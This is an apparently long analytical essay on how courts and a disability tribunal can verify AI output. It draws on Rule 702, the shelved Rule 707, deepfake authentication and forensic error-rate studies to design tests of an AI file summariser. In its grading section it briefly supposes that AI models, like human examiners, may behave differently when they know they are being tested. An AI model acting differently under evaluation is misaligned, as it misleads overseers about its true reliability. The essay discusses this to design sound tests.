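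A bug in Lean illustrates the benefit. Kumar's false disproof was a whole repository of code. Three days after he published it, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "False", a statement that no sound checker can accept. The maintainers issued a fix an hour later, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They did not have to trust Kumar, Gopinathan or any AI model, because the small proof was enough to demonstrate the fault.

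A reproduction proves that a bug exists but doesn't show how much it matters. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug that month with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it too could make Lean accept a false theorem. The maintainers fixed it but judged that it created no new means of attack, because it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who could run such a program already had more direct ways to cheat (Lean (2026)). Someone who knew the software had to make that judgement. Reproducing bugs also cannot show that a program has none left.

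### Why page references are not enough for the tribunal

The disability tribunal's contractor could attach a page number from the claimant's file to every sentence of a summary. If the summary says that the claimant uses a wheelchair outdoors, a tribunal member can open page 212 and see whether a doctor wrote that. The model did not write the file. If a summary has 40 sentences and each takes half a minute to trace (both figures are invented), the check takes 20 minutes, while reading the whole file takes two hours.

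The references do not cover what the summary leaves out. A tribunal that relies on a summary also relies on an unstated claim that the file contains nothing else important, and no page number can support that claim. An accurate sentence can also mislead because of what it omits. For example, the summary may correctly report from page 88 that a claimant can walk 200 metres but leave out the remark on page 91 that she then has to rest for the afternoon.

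To find an omission, a member has to reread the file, which takes up all the time that the summary was supposed to save.

Suppose that 3 percent of summaries contain a critical error, which is an omission in two-thirds of them and a false sentence in the rest. If members traced every sentence and caught every false one, they would still miss the omissions, leaving critical errors in 2 percent of summaries, twice the 1 percent that the tribunal had decided to tolerate. If they caught only four-fifths of the false sentences, the figure would be 2.2 percent, and busy people may well catch fewer.

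The contractor could narrow the gap by having software list the pages that no sentence cites, for a member to look through. This would help with a short file, but if a summary cites 60 pages out of 400, the member still has 340 to read. A second AI model could also search each file for missing evidence, and would probably catch many omissions at little cost. The tribunal would then have to know how often the second model misses something, and both models might fail to read the same handwriting, much as two separately written checkers accepted the same false proof.

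The claimant may be the best check available. She knows she saw a consultant in March, so she can notice without opening the file that the summary leaves the visit out. The tribunal should therefore send her the summary. But some claimants are too ill to answer, and others will not know which letters reached the file or which details matter in law. If the tribunal treated silence as confirmation, it would repeat part of Michigan's mistake.

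The contractor could also claim less by offering the summary as an index to the file, with no assurance that it is complete. The page references would then be enough to check nearly everything the contractor claimed. But members would still have to read the files, so most of the saving would disappear.

If the tribunal wants members to rely on the summaries instead of the files, the contractor has to prove that the system rarely leaves out anything critical. Someone still has to reread files to prove this, but only a sample, as in the 800-hour test described earlier. The contractor should also supply page references, because a claimant's summary can contain a false sentence even when the error rate is low, and a page number lets a member correct it.

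## What courts require of expert and machine evidence

Members of the disability tribunal cannot fully check a summary without rereading the file. Similarly, a juror who hears an engineer testify about why a brake failed usually can't tell whether the explanation is sound. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's methods before the jury hears the opinion. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out what the proponent, the party offering the expert, has to prove.

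### Rule 702 step by step

The proponent has to show that the witness is qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and that the testimony meets four requirements. The tribunal's contractor could use the same list, even though the tribunal is not a federal court.

| Requirement of Rule 702 | What the contractor would have to show |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact | The summaries cover what a claimant can do, and not only her diagnoses |
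| (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | The system received the whole file, and the scans were legible |
| (c) The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods | The system rarely makes critical errors on files of this kind |
| (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | The contractor used the version and settings it had tested, and this file resembles the ones in the test |

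Judges often use five factors from *Daubert* to decide whether a method is reliable: whether anyone has tested it, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. A method can qualify without satisfying all five.

If the opponent objects, the judge decides without the jury whether the expert may testify, sometimes on written statements and sometimes after a hearing where the lawyers question the expert. If the judge allows it, the expert then testifies at trial, where the opponent can cross-examine her.

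The party offering expert testimony must persuade the judge that it more likely than not meets the requirements of Rule 702. This standard applied even before the rule stated it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains that many courts had nonetheless treated the requirements as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved, which juries decide. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 wrote the standard into the rule so that judges would apply it themselves.

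"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge has to be, not how often the method has to work. If the evidence leaves a judge 60 percent sure that fewer than 1 in 100 summaries contain a critical error, the contractor has proved that point, despite a 40 percent chance that the error rate is higher. Rule 702 also sets no maximum error rate, so two judges could read the same test results and disagree about whether the system is reliable. These rules may be workable for one opinion in one trial, but a tribunal that will use the same system on 20,000 files a year has good reason to ask for more than 60 percent certainty.

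### Experts who relied on AI

Some judges have applied these ideas to AI, mostly when an expert used it to form an opinion. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's Reporter, who prepares its drafts, collected examples in an April 2026 memorandum on the U.S. Courts website.

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York dispute over the management of a trust, a damages expert had cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. He could not remember what he had asked it, name the sources it had used or explain how it worked. The court gave Copilot the same prompt more than once and got a different value each time. In October 2024 the court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this calculation, and refused to trust the expert's figures. New York's state courts do not apply Rule 702, but the court asked much the same question about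 reliability.

Since a calculation has one correct result, most of Copilot's varying answers must have been wrong to some degree. The variation doesn't show how large the errors were, and a small one might not matter to a damages award. The missing prompt seems the more serious fault, because without it nobody could repeat the expert's calculation to check the size of the error.

*Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal case in Delaware, concerned the value of eight patents. The defendant's expert used a tool called Derwent, which gives each patent an impact score, but could not explain how it calculated the score. He understood a second tool, IPLytics, but gave its input factors equal weight without saying why. One factor was the number of inventors named on a patent, which the court considered a "dubious" sign of its value. The court excluded his testimony in March 2025. His IPLytics analysis failed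 even though he could explain the tool, because he had no evidence that the resulting figure measured a patent's value.

Courts have been more willing to admit an expert opinion that doesn't depend on AI. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer finished his report on a maul, a heavy tool for splitting logs, and then used ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The court admitted his testimony because it came from his own analysis and decades of experience. The expert in *Weber* had also used AI only as a cross-check, so the rulings presumably differed because of how sound the rest of each opinion was.

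### The lower standard when no expert testifies

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses. A party that offers a machine's output without an expert mainly has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do so by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the process is accurate. This test is easier to meet than Rule 702's, which requires the party to persuade the judge that the method is reliable.

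Courts can require little before admitting machine evidence. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), prosecutors charged Gafford with delaying and embezzling mail. A witness had tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by mailing it to her brother, who received it. She then mailed it to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's residence. Gafford argued that she could not explain how the device worked, but a federal appeals court held that her testimony was a sufficient basis for admitting the tracking evidence.

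One successful test is very little evidence that a tracker is reliable, since one that was wrong half the time would pass half the time. Admitting the AirTag evidence may still have been fair, because an AirTag does a simple job and its many owners can notice when it fails. Capra worries that a court could admit a machine-learning system's output in the same way. With facial recognition, for example, the witness may be an officer who pressed a button and knows nothing about how the system chose the match. The public also has no comparable experience of how often such matches are wrong.

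Courts sometimes exclude evidence because it has not been properly authenticated. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from SkyECC, an encrypted phone network. The defence argued that somebody had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets. The prosecutors' only evidence of how they were made was a certificate stating in general terms that the files were copies of data the police had collected. The court refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof that they were accurate. Capra approves of the caution but thinks the court may have used the wrong rule, since authentication is not really about reliability.

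Under the two rules together, an expert who relies on an AI tool has to show that the tool is reliable, while a witness who knows nothing about it may only have to describe using it. A proponent with a doubtful tool can therefore be better off without an expert.

### What Rule 707 would have required

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, came up with the idea for a rule to close this gap. The committee published its version, proposed Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publication, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

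The proposal applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert witness and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. The court could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The proposal exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

In a draft note, the committee said judges should consider whether the training data represented the people involved in the case and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. The committee expected that a proponent would find these standards hard, and sometimes impossible, to meet without an expert. It also suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable, or unreliable, just because a machine produced it.

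The committee held two public hearings in January 2026 and received 59 comments on the rule. By Capra's count, three supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many opponents disagreed about whether the rule was too strict or too lenient.

### Was the rule needed?

The Justice Department argued that the committee was trying to solve a problem that had hardly appeared. One witness searched the case law as of January and found nobody offering generative AI conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). This is relevant but fairly weak evidence, because judges often have no reason to write an opinion about evidence that nobody challenged. The search also did not cover facial recognition and other tools that do not generate text or images.

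Nicole Owens, the federal public defender in Idaho, said her colleagues were already seeing such evidence, and that prosecutors increasingly introduce the output of analytical software through police witnesses who did not design or test it. In her view, software that only copies a phone's contents may not require an expert witness, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who the key contacts are is doing an expert's work. Prosecutors offer more of this evidence than defenders do, so both sides had an interest in how they answered. Still, Owens described what happens in actual cases, and the Department did not really explain why those cases don't count.

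The Department also argued that judges could rely on existing rules, including those on authentication and unfairly prejudicial evidence. The American Bar Association likewise called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Capra replied that no federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable. The standard for authentication is low, and Owens pointed out that the rule on prejudice starts from the assumption that evidence is admissible. Capra's reply seems right, and *Gafford* supports it.

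The Department was also concerned that an expert who uses AI might need a second expert to vouch for the software. A doctor, for instance, might be able to interpret an AI reading of a scan but not to prove that the software is accurate. But *Weber* and *Jackson* suggest that courts already expect somebody to supply that proof, so Rule 707 would have added little to the burden on parties who call experts.

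Capra pointed out that federal rules take years to make. Even if the committee had published a revised version in the summer of 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028. A committee that waits for many bad cases before acting will leave courts without a rule as those cases accumulate.

### Too broad, too costly or too lenient

Plaintiffs' lawyers objected mainly to the rule's scope. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents them, complained that "machine-generated" could cover almost any device or software. It also criticized the exemption for simple instruments, noting the "vast difference" between a Google Maps result and a reading from a mercury thermometer. Other lawyers listed dashcam videos, fetal heart monitors and truckers' electronic logs as evidence the rule might endanger.

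Capra replied that the rule would not cover these examples, because it applied only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Dashcam footage contains no expert opinion. But so many lawyers made this same mistake that the proposal's wording was probably at fault, and misreadings of a rule lead to needless disputes.

Critics also objected to the cost of proving that a tool is reliable. If an expert charged a hypothetical $20,000 for that proof, the expense would be minor in a $10 million patent case but would make a $30,000 injury claim pointless. The party offering the evidence may be unable to buy the proof at all if the developer keeps the details of the system secret. One lawyer said the expense would violate the constitutional right to a jury trial in civil cases.

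Roth saw no reason to expect extra cost, since parties already argue about software when an expert relies on it. This seems too optimistic, because the rule would make a difference in cases where nobody would otherwise have called an expert, and somebody would usually have to pay for one.

Some of the cost would only shift to the other party, though. If an officer can introduce a facial recognition match without an expert, a defendant who believes the match is wrong has to find an expert to challenge it. The prosecution is usually better able to pay, and it chose the tool. When an injured worker offers a machine's output against a large company, the cost of an expert falls on the party with less money, so the cost objection has more force in civil cases than in criminal ones.

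Proponents could also share the cost if courts accepted the same proof in many cases. The Justice Department was concerned that, because a hearing under Rule 707 would often be about a tool rather than one expert's opinion, a ruling in one case could affect later ones, and parties might choose their cases strategically. That could happen, but reusing proof is the best way to make it affordable. A developer could pay for one independent validation study, and each proponent would then only have to show that the study covers a case like theirs.

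Business groups had the opposite complaint from the plaintiffs' lawyers and thought the proposal too permissive. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, objected that the text did not require an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, wanted a stricter standard than "more likely than not" for output that no expert presents, since nobody can cross-examine a machine. Several civil liberties groups that rarely side with business, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also wanted to require an expert. The ACLU pointed out that documents about a tool often come from the company that sells it to the police.

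Capra answered that the rule would make AI evidence harder to admit than it is now. He also rejected a separate standard for AI, because courts would then apply one test to a tool when an expert relied on it and another when no expert testified. He left the committee to decide whether to require an expert in every case.

### The decision not to go ahead

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It considered three redrafts. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable, one ordinarily required an expert but allowed exceptions, and one required an expert at the trial as well. Members preferred the version with exceptions, which Furman sets out in full.

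The redraft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires the proponent to give notice before offering the evidence. It does not apply to facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof, as courts already do with distances from Google Maps. In exceptional circumstances, a judge may rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in place of an expert. These changes address most of the objections about scope and some of the business groups' concerns, but they would probably raise proponents' costs, because a proponent would now ordinarily need an expert.

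The Advisory Committee's members wanted advice from technical specialists and trial lawyers before publishing anything again, so they scheduled a conference for October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged them to consider whether an opponent can properly challenge AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. By autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid worries about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. As of late 2026, Rule 707 is not in force, and a proponent can still avoid Rule 702 by offering AI output without an expert.

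### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed a different way to close the gap, by extending the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof that it is true. A police officer generally cannot testify that a neighbour told her the defendant did it, but no evidence rule squarely prevents her from testifying that ChatGPT told her so. In *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Solum (2026) highly recommends Bellin's proposal.

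Applying the hearsay rules to AI statements is attractive because judges already know the rules and would exclude such statements by default. An officer could no longer repeat a chatbot's conclusion unless an exception applied. Bellin thinks the existing exceptions are well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad, and he does not want to exclude all AI statements.

The exceptions may be the weak point in Bellin's approach. Many of them depend on circumstances that make people likely to be truthful or careful. Courts admit routine business records, for example, partly because a company relies on them and has a motive to keep them accurate. But a company can rely on records that an AI system produces every day without anyone having measured how often they are wrong. The current version of this exception also requires the opponent to show that a record is untrustworthy. If courts applied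 it unchanged to AI summaries, the burden would return to the person with the least information about the system. Bellin's approach seems better for stopping an officer from quoting ChatGPT than for deciding whether a widely used tool is accurate enough.

### Suspected deepfakes

When a video may be fabricated, a court has to decide whether the events in it happened, and the error rate of the AI system that may have made it doesn't help. Under the committee's draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, the challenger first has to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the recording, at least in part. The proponent then has to prove that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

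At present, a witness's testimony that he recognises the people in a video can be enough for a court to let the jury see it. Under the draft, that testimony would ordinarily not meet the proponent's burden once the challenger had brought evidence of fabrication, because a good fake also shows recognisable people.

The challenger's threshold is hard to set. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anyone could meet it if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested evidence about where a file came from might be enough. Furman thought a defendant might meet it fairly easily, perhaps by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Accepting a sworn denial could let defendants challenge almost any recording of themselves, but the victim of a perfect fake may have no other evidence.

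The English presumption about computers divides the burden similarly. But this is fairer for recordings, because a person knows whether she was in the room, while a subpostmaster could not see what had gone wrong inside Horizon.

Federal courts also show little sign so far of needing the rule urgently. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45 percent) replied. Only 15 of those had faced a deepfake challenge. The committee has kept the draft in reserve so it can act quickly if the number rises.

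### Can testing replace an explanation?

Nobody can fully explain why a large language model wrote a particular sentence. A court that required a full explanation would have to exclude all output from these models, however well they performed in tests.

Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito come close to this position in *Machines Like Me* (2024), which Capra quotes at length. They argue that *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method as well as the result, and that a neural network gives the judge no method to assess. One of their examples is an image system that seemed to recognise horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures.

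That example is at least as good an argument for better tests. The system will score well for the wrong reason if the test pictures come from the same collection, but its score will fall sharply once they include horses without the tag. Testers can therefore discover the failure without looking inside the system.

Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, in another article in Capra's memorandum, *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), would accept good independent tests in place of an explanation. They borrow a question from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote an AI textbook: would you rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has flown safely 100 times without a guaranteed explanation?

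Most people would presumably choose the aircraft that has flown. But 100 safe flights are weaker evidence than they sound, because an aircraft with a 3 percent chance of crashing on each flight would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 in a row. They are also little evidence of how the aircraft would handle a storm if every flight took place in calm weather. An engineer who understands why the wings hold can work out what a storm would do to them, so an explanation is most useful for cases the tests did not cover.

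The committee took a middle position in its draft note. If nobody can explain how a process works, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not proved it reliable. The proponent can overcome this by showing how the developer trained the system and producing validation studies with a low error rate. This approach is sensible, though its starting point may give too little weight to strong test results and too much to a plausible explanation without tests. In *Jackson*, for example, the expert could explain IPLytics, but the court still had no reason to believe its scores.

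Testing alone should be able to qualify an unexplained system for a narrow use if the test is large enough and its cases closely resemble those in which people will rely on the system. The proponent also has to connect the test to the disputed output by recording the prompt, version and input. The expert in *Weber* could not have made that connection even with an excellent published study of Copilot.

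Variation between runs need not disqualify a system either. The New York City Bar Association asked whether courts would consider language models inherently unreliable because they can answer the same prompt differently. A tester can run each case several times and count the critical errors across all the runs. If a system leaves out a consultant's letter on one run in five, those omissions count as errors, while changes in wording do not.

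When Feigenson and Carney wrote, they knew of no tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*, which they attributed partly to developers keeping their code secret. They concluded that without credible test results, a court should probably exclude a model's output, even if someone can explain how the model works. The tribunal's contractor can produce such results without the code by comparing a sample of summaries with the files they summarize.

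## Measuring error rates, as forensic science learned to do

Fingerprint and firearms examiners, like AI systems, cannot fully explain how they reach their conclusions. Courts accepted those conclusions for about a century before anyone properly measured how often they were wrong. Forensic scientists eventually did so by comparing examiners' conclusions with known answers, without asking how the examiners had reached them.

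### Why court acceptance was not evidence

*Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) traces US rulings on whether an expert can match a bullet to a gun. The first judges were sceptical and thought jurors could compare the marks themselves. Later judges accepted experts who made bolder claims, and the practice spread across the country. Fingerprint matching had a similar history. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* lists long acceptance by courts among the reasons people believed in the method, which some called infallible. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in every 11 million cases.

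These rulings contained almost no information about error rates, because a court rarely learns whether an examiner was right. If an examiner wrongly matches a bullet to a defendant's gun and the jury convicts, the case looks like another success, and the next judge can cite it as a reason to accept the method.

DNA analysis finally let researchers check some old cases independently. In 2002 FBI scientists used it to recheck hairs that the bureau's examiners had compared under a microscope. The examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 comparisons, but in 9 of those the hairs came from different people.

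### PCAST's two requirements

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reported on several forensic methods after reviewing more than 2,000 papers. It concluded that experience, professional consensus and accreditation cannot replace a measured error rate, meaning how often examiners are wrong in tests where someone else knows the right answer.

PCAST's first requirement, foundational validity, is that the method works in general. Studies must show that it is repeatable (an examiner who sees the same samples again reaches the same conclusion), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate enough for its intended use. The second, validity as applied, is that the examiner used the method properly in this case. She must have shown in tests that she can do the work, and other scientists must be able to review her procedures and notes. The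 samples in the studies must be relevant to the case, and she must not claim more certainty than the studies support.

PCAST matched these requirements to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702, and the disability tribunal needs evidence of both as well.

For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST accepted only black-box studies as proof of foundational validity. In these studies, many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know, and the researchers count the errors without looking at how the examiners reached their answers. PCAST also wanted more than one such study, by separate groups.

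### The FBI's fingerprint study

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners for the FBI. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, each with a latent print, the often smudged kind people leave on objects by accident, and a print taken deliberately from a known person. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the latent ones.

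Each examiner received about 100 pairs and could not return to earlier ones. For each pair, they first decided whether the latent print was good enough to use, then chose identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive.

A false positive is a reported match between prints from different fingers. The examiners made 6 in 4,083 comparisons of different-finger pairs, or about 0.15 percent. PCAST excluded the 455 inconclusive answers and got 6 in 3,628, or 1 in 604. Because the observed rate could be low by chance, PCAST also reported an upper bound of 1 in 306, the highest error rate compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence. PCAST thought jurors should hear the upper bound because it considered understating the risk the greater danger.

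The false-match rate of 1 in 306 applies to a single comparison. If an examiner compares a latent print with 20 close candidates from a database, none of whom left it, the chance of at least one false match at that rate is about 6 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

False negatives, where the examiner excluded a print that did come from the same finger, were far more common, at 7.5 percent. One reason is that examiners consider false positives the more serious error. The tribunal has to worry at least as much about false negatives, such as a summary that omits a consultant's letter. A single "accuracy" figure could hide a high rate of omissions if the rate of invented facts is low.

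A second black-box study, by the Miami-Dade police, found 42 false positives in 995 conclusive comparisons, with an upper bound of 1 in 18 on the false positive rate. This was far worse than the FBI's result, although the different-finger pairs should have been easier. The researchers suspected that 35 of the errors were clerical, and without those the upper bound would have been 1 in 73. PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results, and clerical mistakes can also lead to wrongful convictions. The gap between the studies is a good reason not to treat either figure as the error rate of fingerprint examination everywhere.

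### What to do with "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners also have three main answers: identification, elimination and inconclusive. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), researchers almost always count inconclusive answers as correct. The table shows how much this can change the error rate. It uses only pairs from different sources, and the firearms figures are invented.

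| | FBI fingerprint study | Invented firearms study |
|---|---|---|
| False identifications | 6 | 5 |
| Correct exclusions or eliminations | 3,622 | 495 |
| Inconclusive answers | 455 | 500 |
| Error rate if inconclusive is correct | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Error rate if inconclusive is missing | 0.17% | 1.0% |
| Error rate if inconclusive is wrong | 11.3% | 50.5% |

If "inconclusive" is always counted as correct, an examiner who gives that answer every time gets a perfect score. But always counting it as wrong is unfair, since a crushed bullet may not carry enough marks for anyone to decide. PCAST leaves these answers out, which suits a court because the evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite conclusion. Leaving them out works only if examiners are as willing to reach a conclusion in real cases as they are in the test.

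Examiners may be more willing to reach a conclusion in real cases. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports a survey in which firearms examiners called about 20 percent of their real cases inconclusive, whereas the rate in studies has exceeded 50 percent. Harder samples in the studies could explain some of this gap. But suppose the examiners in the invented study would have called only 200 of the pairs inconclusive in real casework. They would have reached conclusions on 300 more pairs, presumably the harder ones. If 5 percent of those 300 conclusions were false identifications, the error rate among all conclusions would rise from 1 percent to 2.5 percent (20 in 800).

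Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock cases into examiners' routine work to measure their ordinary behaviour. Some examiners recognised the mock cases, one by the smell of an old gun. A 2025 analysis led by Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist and criminologist, found that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive". This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it comes from one laboratory with 11 examiners, and by March 2026 the journal that published the analysis was investigating concerns about it.

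The error rates in the largest recent results still look low. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports false-positive rates of about 0.7 percent for bullets and 0.9 percent for cartridge cases, based on 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners. Maria Cuellar, a statistician who helped review 28 validation studies, thinks the studies' designs are too poor to support such figures. She told Undark that nobody knows how bad the true rate is, which does not show that it is bad.

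### DNA mixtures and the limits of easy tests

A sample from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results would be if the suspect had contributed than if he had not. To validate a program, researchers mix DNA from known people in known proportions and check whether the program distinguishes contributors from non-contributors. They also have to vary the number of people, their shares of the sample, the total amount of DNA and the people's genetic similarity.

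PCAST found in 2016 that the evidence supported using some programs on DNA mixtures from up to three people. In a three-person mixture, the smallest contributor had to supply at least 20 percent of the intact DNA, and there had to be enough DNA overall. PCAST found little evidence beyond those limits. The papers it cited on four-person mixtures had tested TrueAllele on 7 and 17 distinct mixtures, and STRmix on 2 and 3. The programs' developers had done most of the validation studies themselves. PCAST expected the validated range to grow as researchers published more tests.

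A program's success on simple DNA mixtures is poor evidence that it can interpret complex ones, because the main difficulties barely arise in simple mixtures. When more people contribute, more of their genetic markers overlap. When somebody contributes very little, some of that person's markers may not show up, and a small signal may be either a real marker or a by-product of copying another person's DNA.

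In a New York murder case in 2016, the programs STRmix and TrueAllele gave different results on whether the defendant had contributed about 1 percent of a DNA sample. The judge excluded the evidence because its validity had not been tested enough, and the defendant was later acquitted. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because his program's likelihood ratios could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person. PCAST (2017) replied that the mathematics rests on assumptions about how DNA samples behave, and that only tests can show whether those assumptions are true. Inspecting the source code can reveal programming mistakes, but not whether the assumptions are true.

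Firearms research had a similar gap. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues note that no study before theirs had measured examiners' accuracy on damaged bullets, which are common at crime scenes. The tribunal's contractor would leave the same kind of gap if it tested only on easy files, such as short, typed ones.

### The objections to PCAST

The US Department of Justice declined to follow PCAST's recommendations and at first complained that the report had ignored numerous suitable studies. When PCAST asked for them, 26 parties responded and cited more than 400 papers, but PCAST found no further black-box study of the disputed methods that met its standards. In December 2016 the Department said it had no additional studies to offer. According to an abstract from AAFS (2018), a forensic science conference, PCAST's report was not peer reviewed and did not follow a standard protocol for reviewing literature.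 Those criticisms are reasonable, but they do not show that the disputed methods had been adequately tested.

In a later statement, the Department of Justice argued that PCAST was wrong to treat pattern comparison as a science of measurement, because examiners observe and judge patterns without measuring them. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "measurement". A bullet either came from a particular gun or did not, so researchers can count wrong answers however the examiner reached them.

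The Department also argued that no scientific authority requires every study to meet all of PCAST's design criteria, and that imperfect studies can support one another. They can if their weaknesses differ, but many older firearms studies shared the same one. The right gun was always among the choices, so examiners could sometimes find it by elimination. According to PCAST, these studies understated the false-positive rate by more than 100-fold. Agreement among studies with this flaw doesn't show that their error rates are accurate.

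The Department's best argument is that an error rate from a study may not match the chance of error in a particular case. Examiners differ in skill, some comparisons are harder than others, and laboratories often have a second examiner check an identification. In one firearms study, a few examiners made most of the errors. PCAST acknowledged that the studies do not fully reproduce casework, but said real error rates could also be higher, since examiners may hear about a confession or other evidence that biases them.

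If a court can't use a study's error rate to judge the next case, though, it can't use the study's low number of errors either, and it would again be relying on experience that nobody has measured. A better response is to test each laboratory's own examiners on realistic cases, as Houston does.

The argument is weaker against AI in one respect, because the contractor can test the same version that will write every summary, whereas a study of 169 examiners may not include the one who testifies. The difficulty of the files matters just as much.

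### Making the reference standard

To test its AI's summaries, the contractor needs a reference standard, which is a trusted answer to score them against. Firearms researchers can create one by firing a known gun. A real claimant's file has no single correct summary, so trained readers must read the file and list the facts that a summary must include.

The readers should finish their list before they see the AI's summary. According to PCAST, FBI scientists found that in more than 90 percent of identifications, fingerprint examiners changed the features they had marked on the latent print after seeing an apparently matching print. A reader who starts from a summary may likewise look for what it mentions and overlook what it leaves out.

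Readers will also disagree about what matters. Two readers could review each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements, much as in the AIM-NASH study. For the 400-file test described earlier, the first two would together need at least 1,600 hours, or $96,000 at $60 an hour. If that is too expensive, the contractor could use a second reader for perhaps 100 of the files, which would show how often a single reader misses something.

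A tester can also insert an invented consultant's letter into copies of some files and see whether the summaries mention it. The tester then knows the right answer for certain. But an inserted letter may stand out, as Houston's old gun did, so this test should only supplement the one on real files.

### Keeping the test files unseen

A test set is contaminated if the system or the people adjusting it have already seen the cases. The system may then do well because it has memorised answers or because its instructions suit those cases. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) notes that courts often do not know how good or representative a vendor's private test data are.

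Claimants' medical files are confidential, so the model's developer probably did not train on them. The greater risk is that the contractor used some of them to improve the instructions it gives the model. The tribunal should therefore choose the test files after the contractor has committed to a version, and keep the reference answers to itself. If the system fails and the contractor changes it, the next test needs new files.

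### Counting the files the system declines

The system may be right to decline a file it cannot read, but the contractor has to report how often this happens. Suppose it declines 120 of 400 files and makes critical errors in 3 of the other 280. If the contractor counts the declined files as correct, the error rate is 0.75 percent, which is below the tribunal's limit of 1 percent. Among the summaries the tribunal would use, the rate is 1.07 percent, which is above the limit even before allowing for chance. The tribunal should judge the system on the second figure and note that people will have to read the 30 percent of files it declined.

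### Choosing who grades

Graders should not know whether a person or the AI wrote a summary. Scientific American describes a Rhode Island firearms case in which later examiners knew that the first had declared a match, and overlooked the same discrepancies as the first. Context can also push examiners away from declaring a match. In a small experiment described by PCAST, five fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examined pairs they had matched years earlier. The researchers led them to believe each pair was from a notorious FBI misidentification, and four of the five no longer found a match.

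The tribunal could mix human and AI summaries in the same format and ask graders to mark each required fact as present, absent or wrong. This would also give the tribunal the human error rate it needs for comparison. The Houston results reported by Undark suggest that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, and AI models may too. The test files should therefore reach the system in the same way as ordinary ones.

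An AI model could do the grading for much less money, and might well detect a missing letter more reliably than a tired reader. But someone first has to test it on summaries with known errors. Suppose 1.2 percent of summaries contain a critical error and the grader catches 80 percent of them, with no false alarms. The measured rate would be 0.96 percent, so a system that should fail would pass. The contractor can correct the figure if it knows that the grader misses a fifth of the errors.

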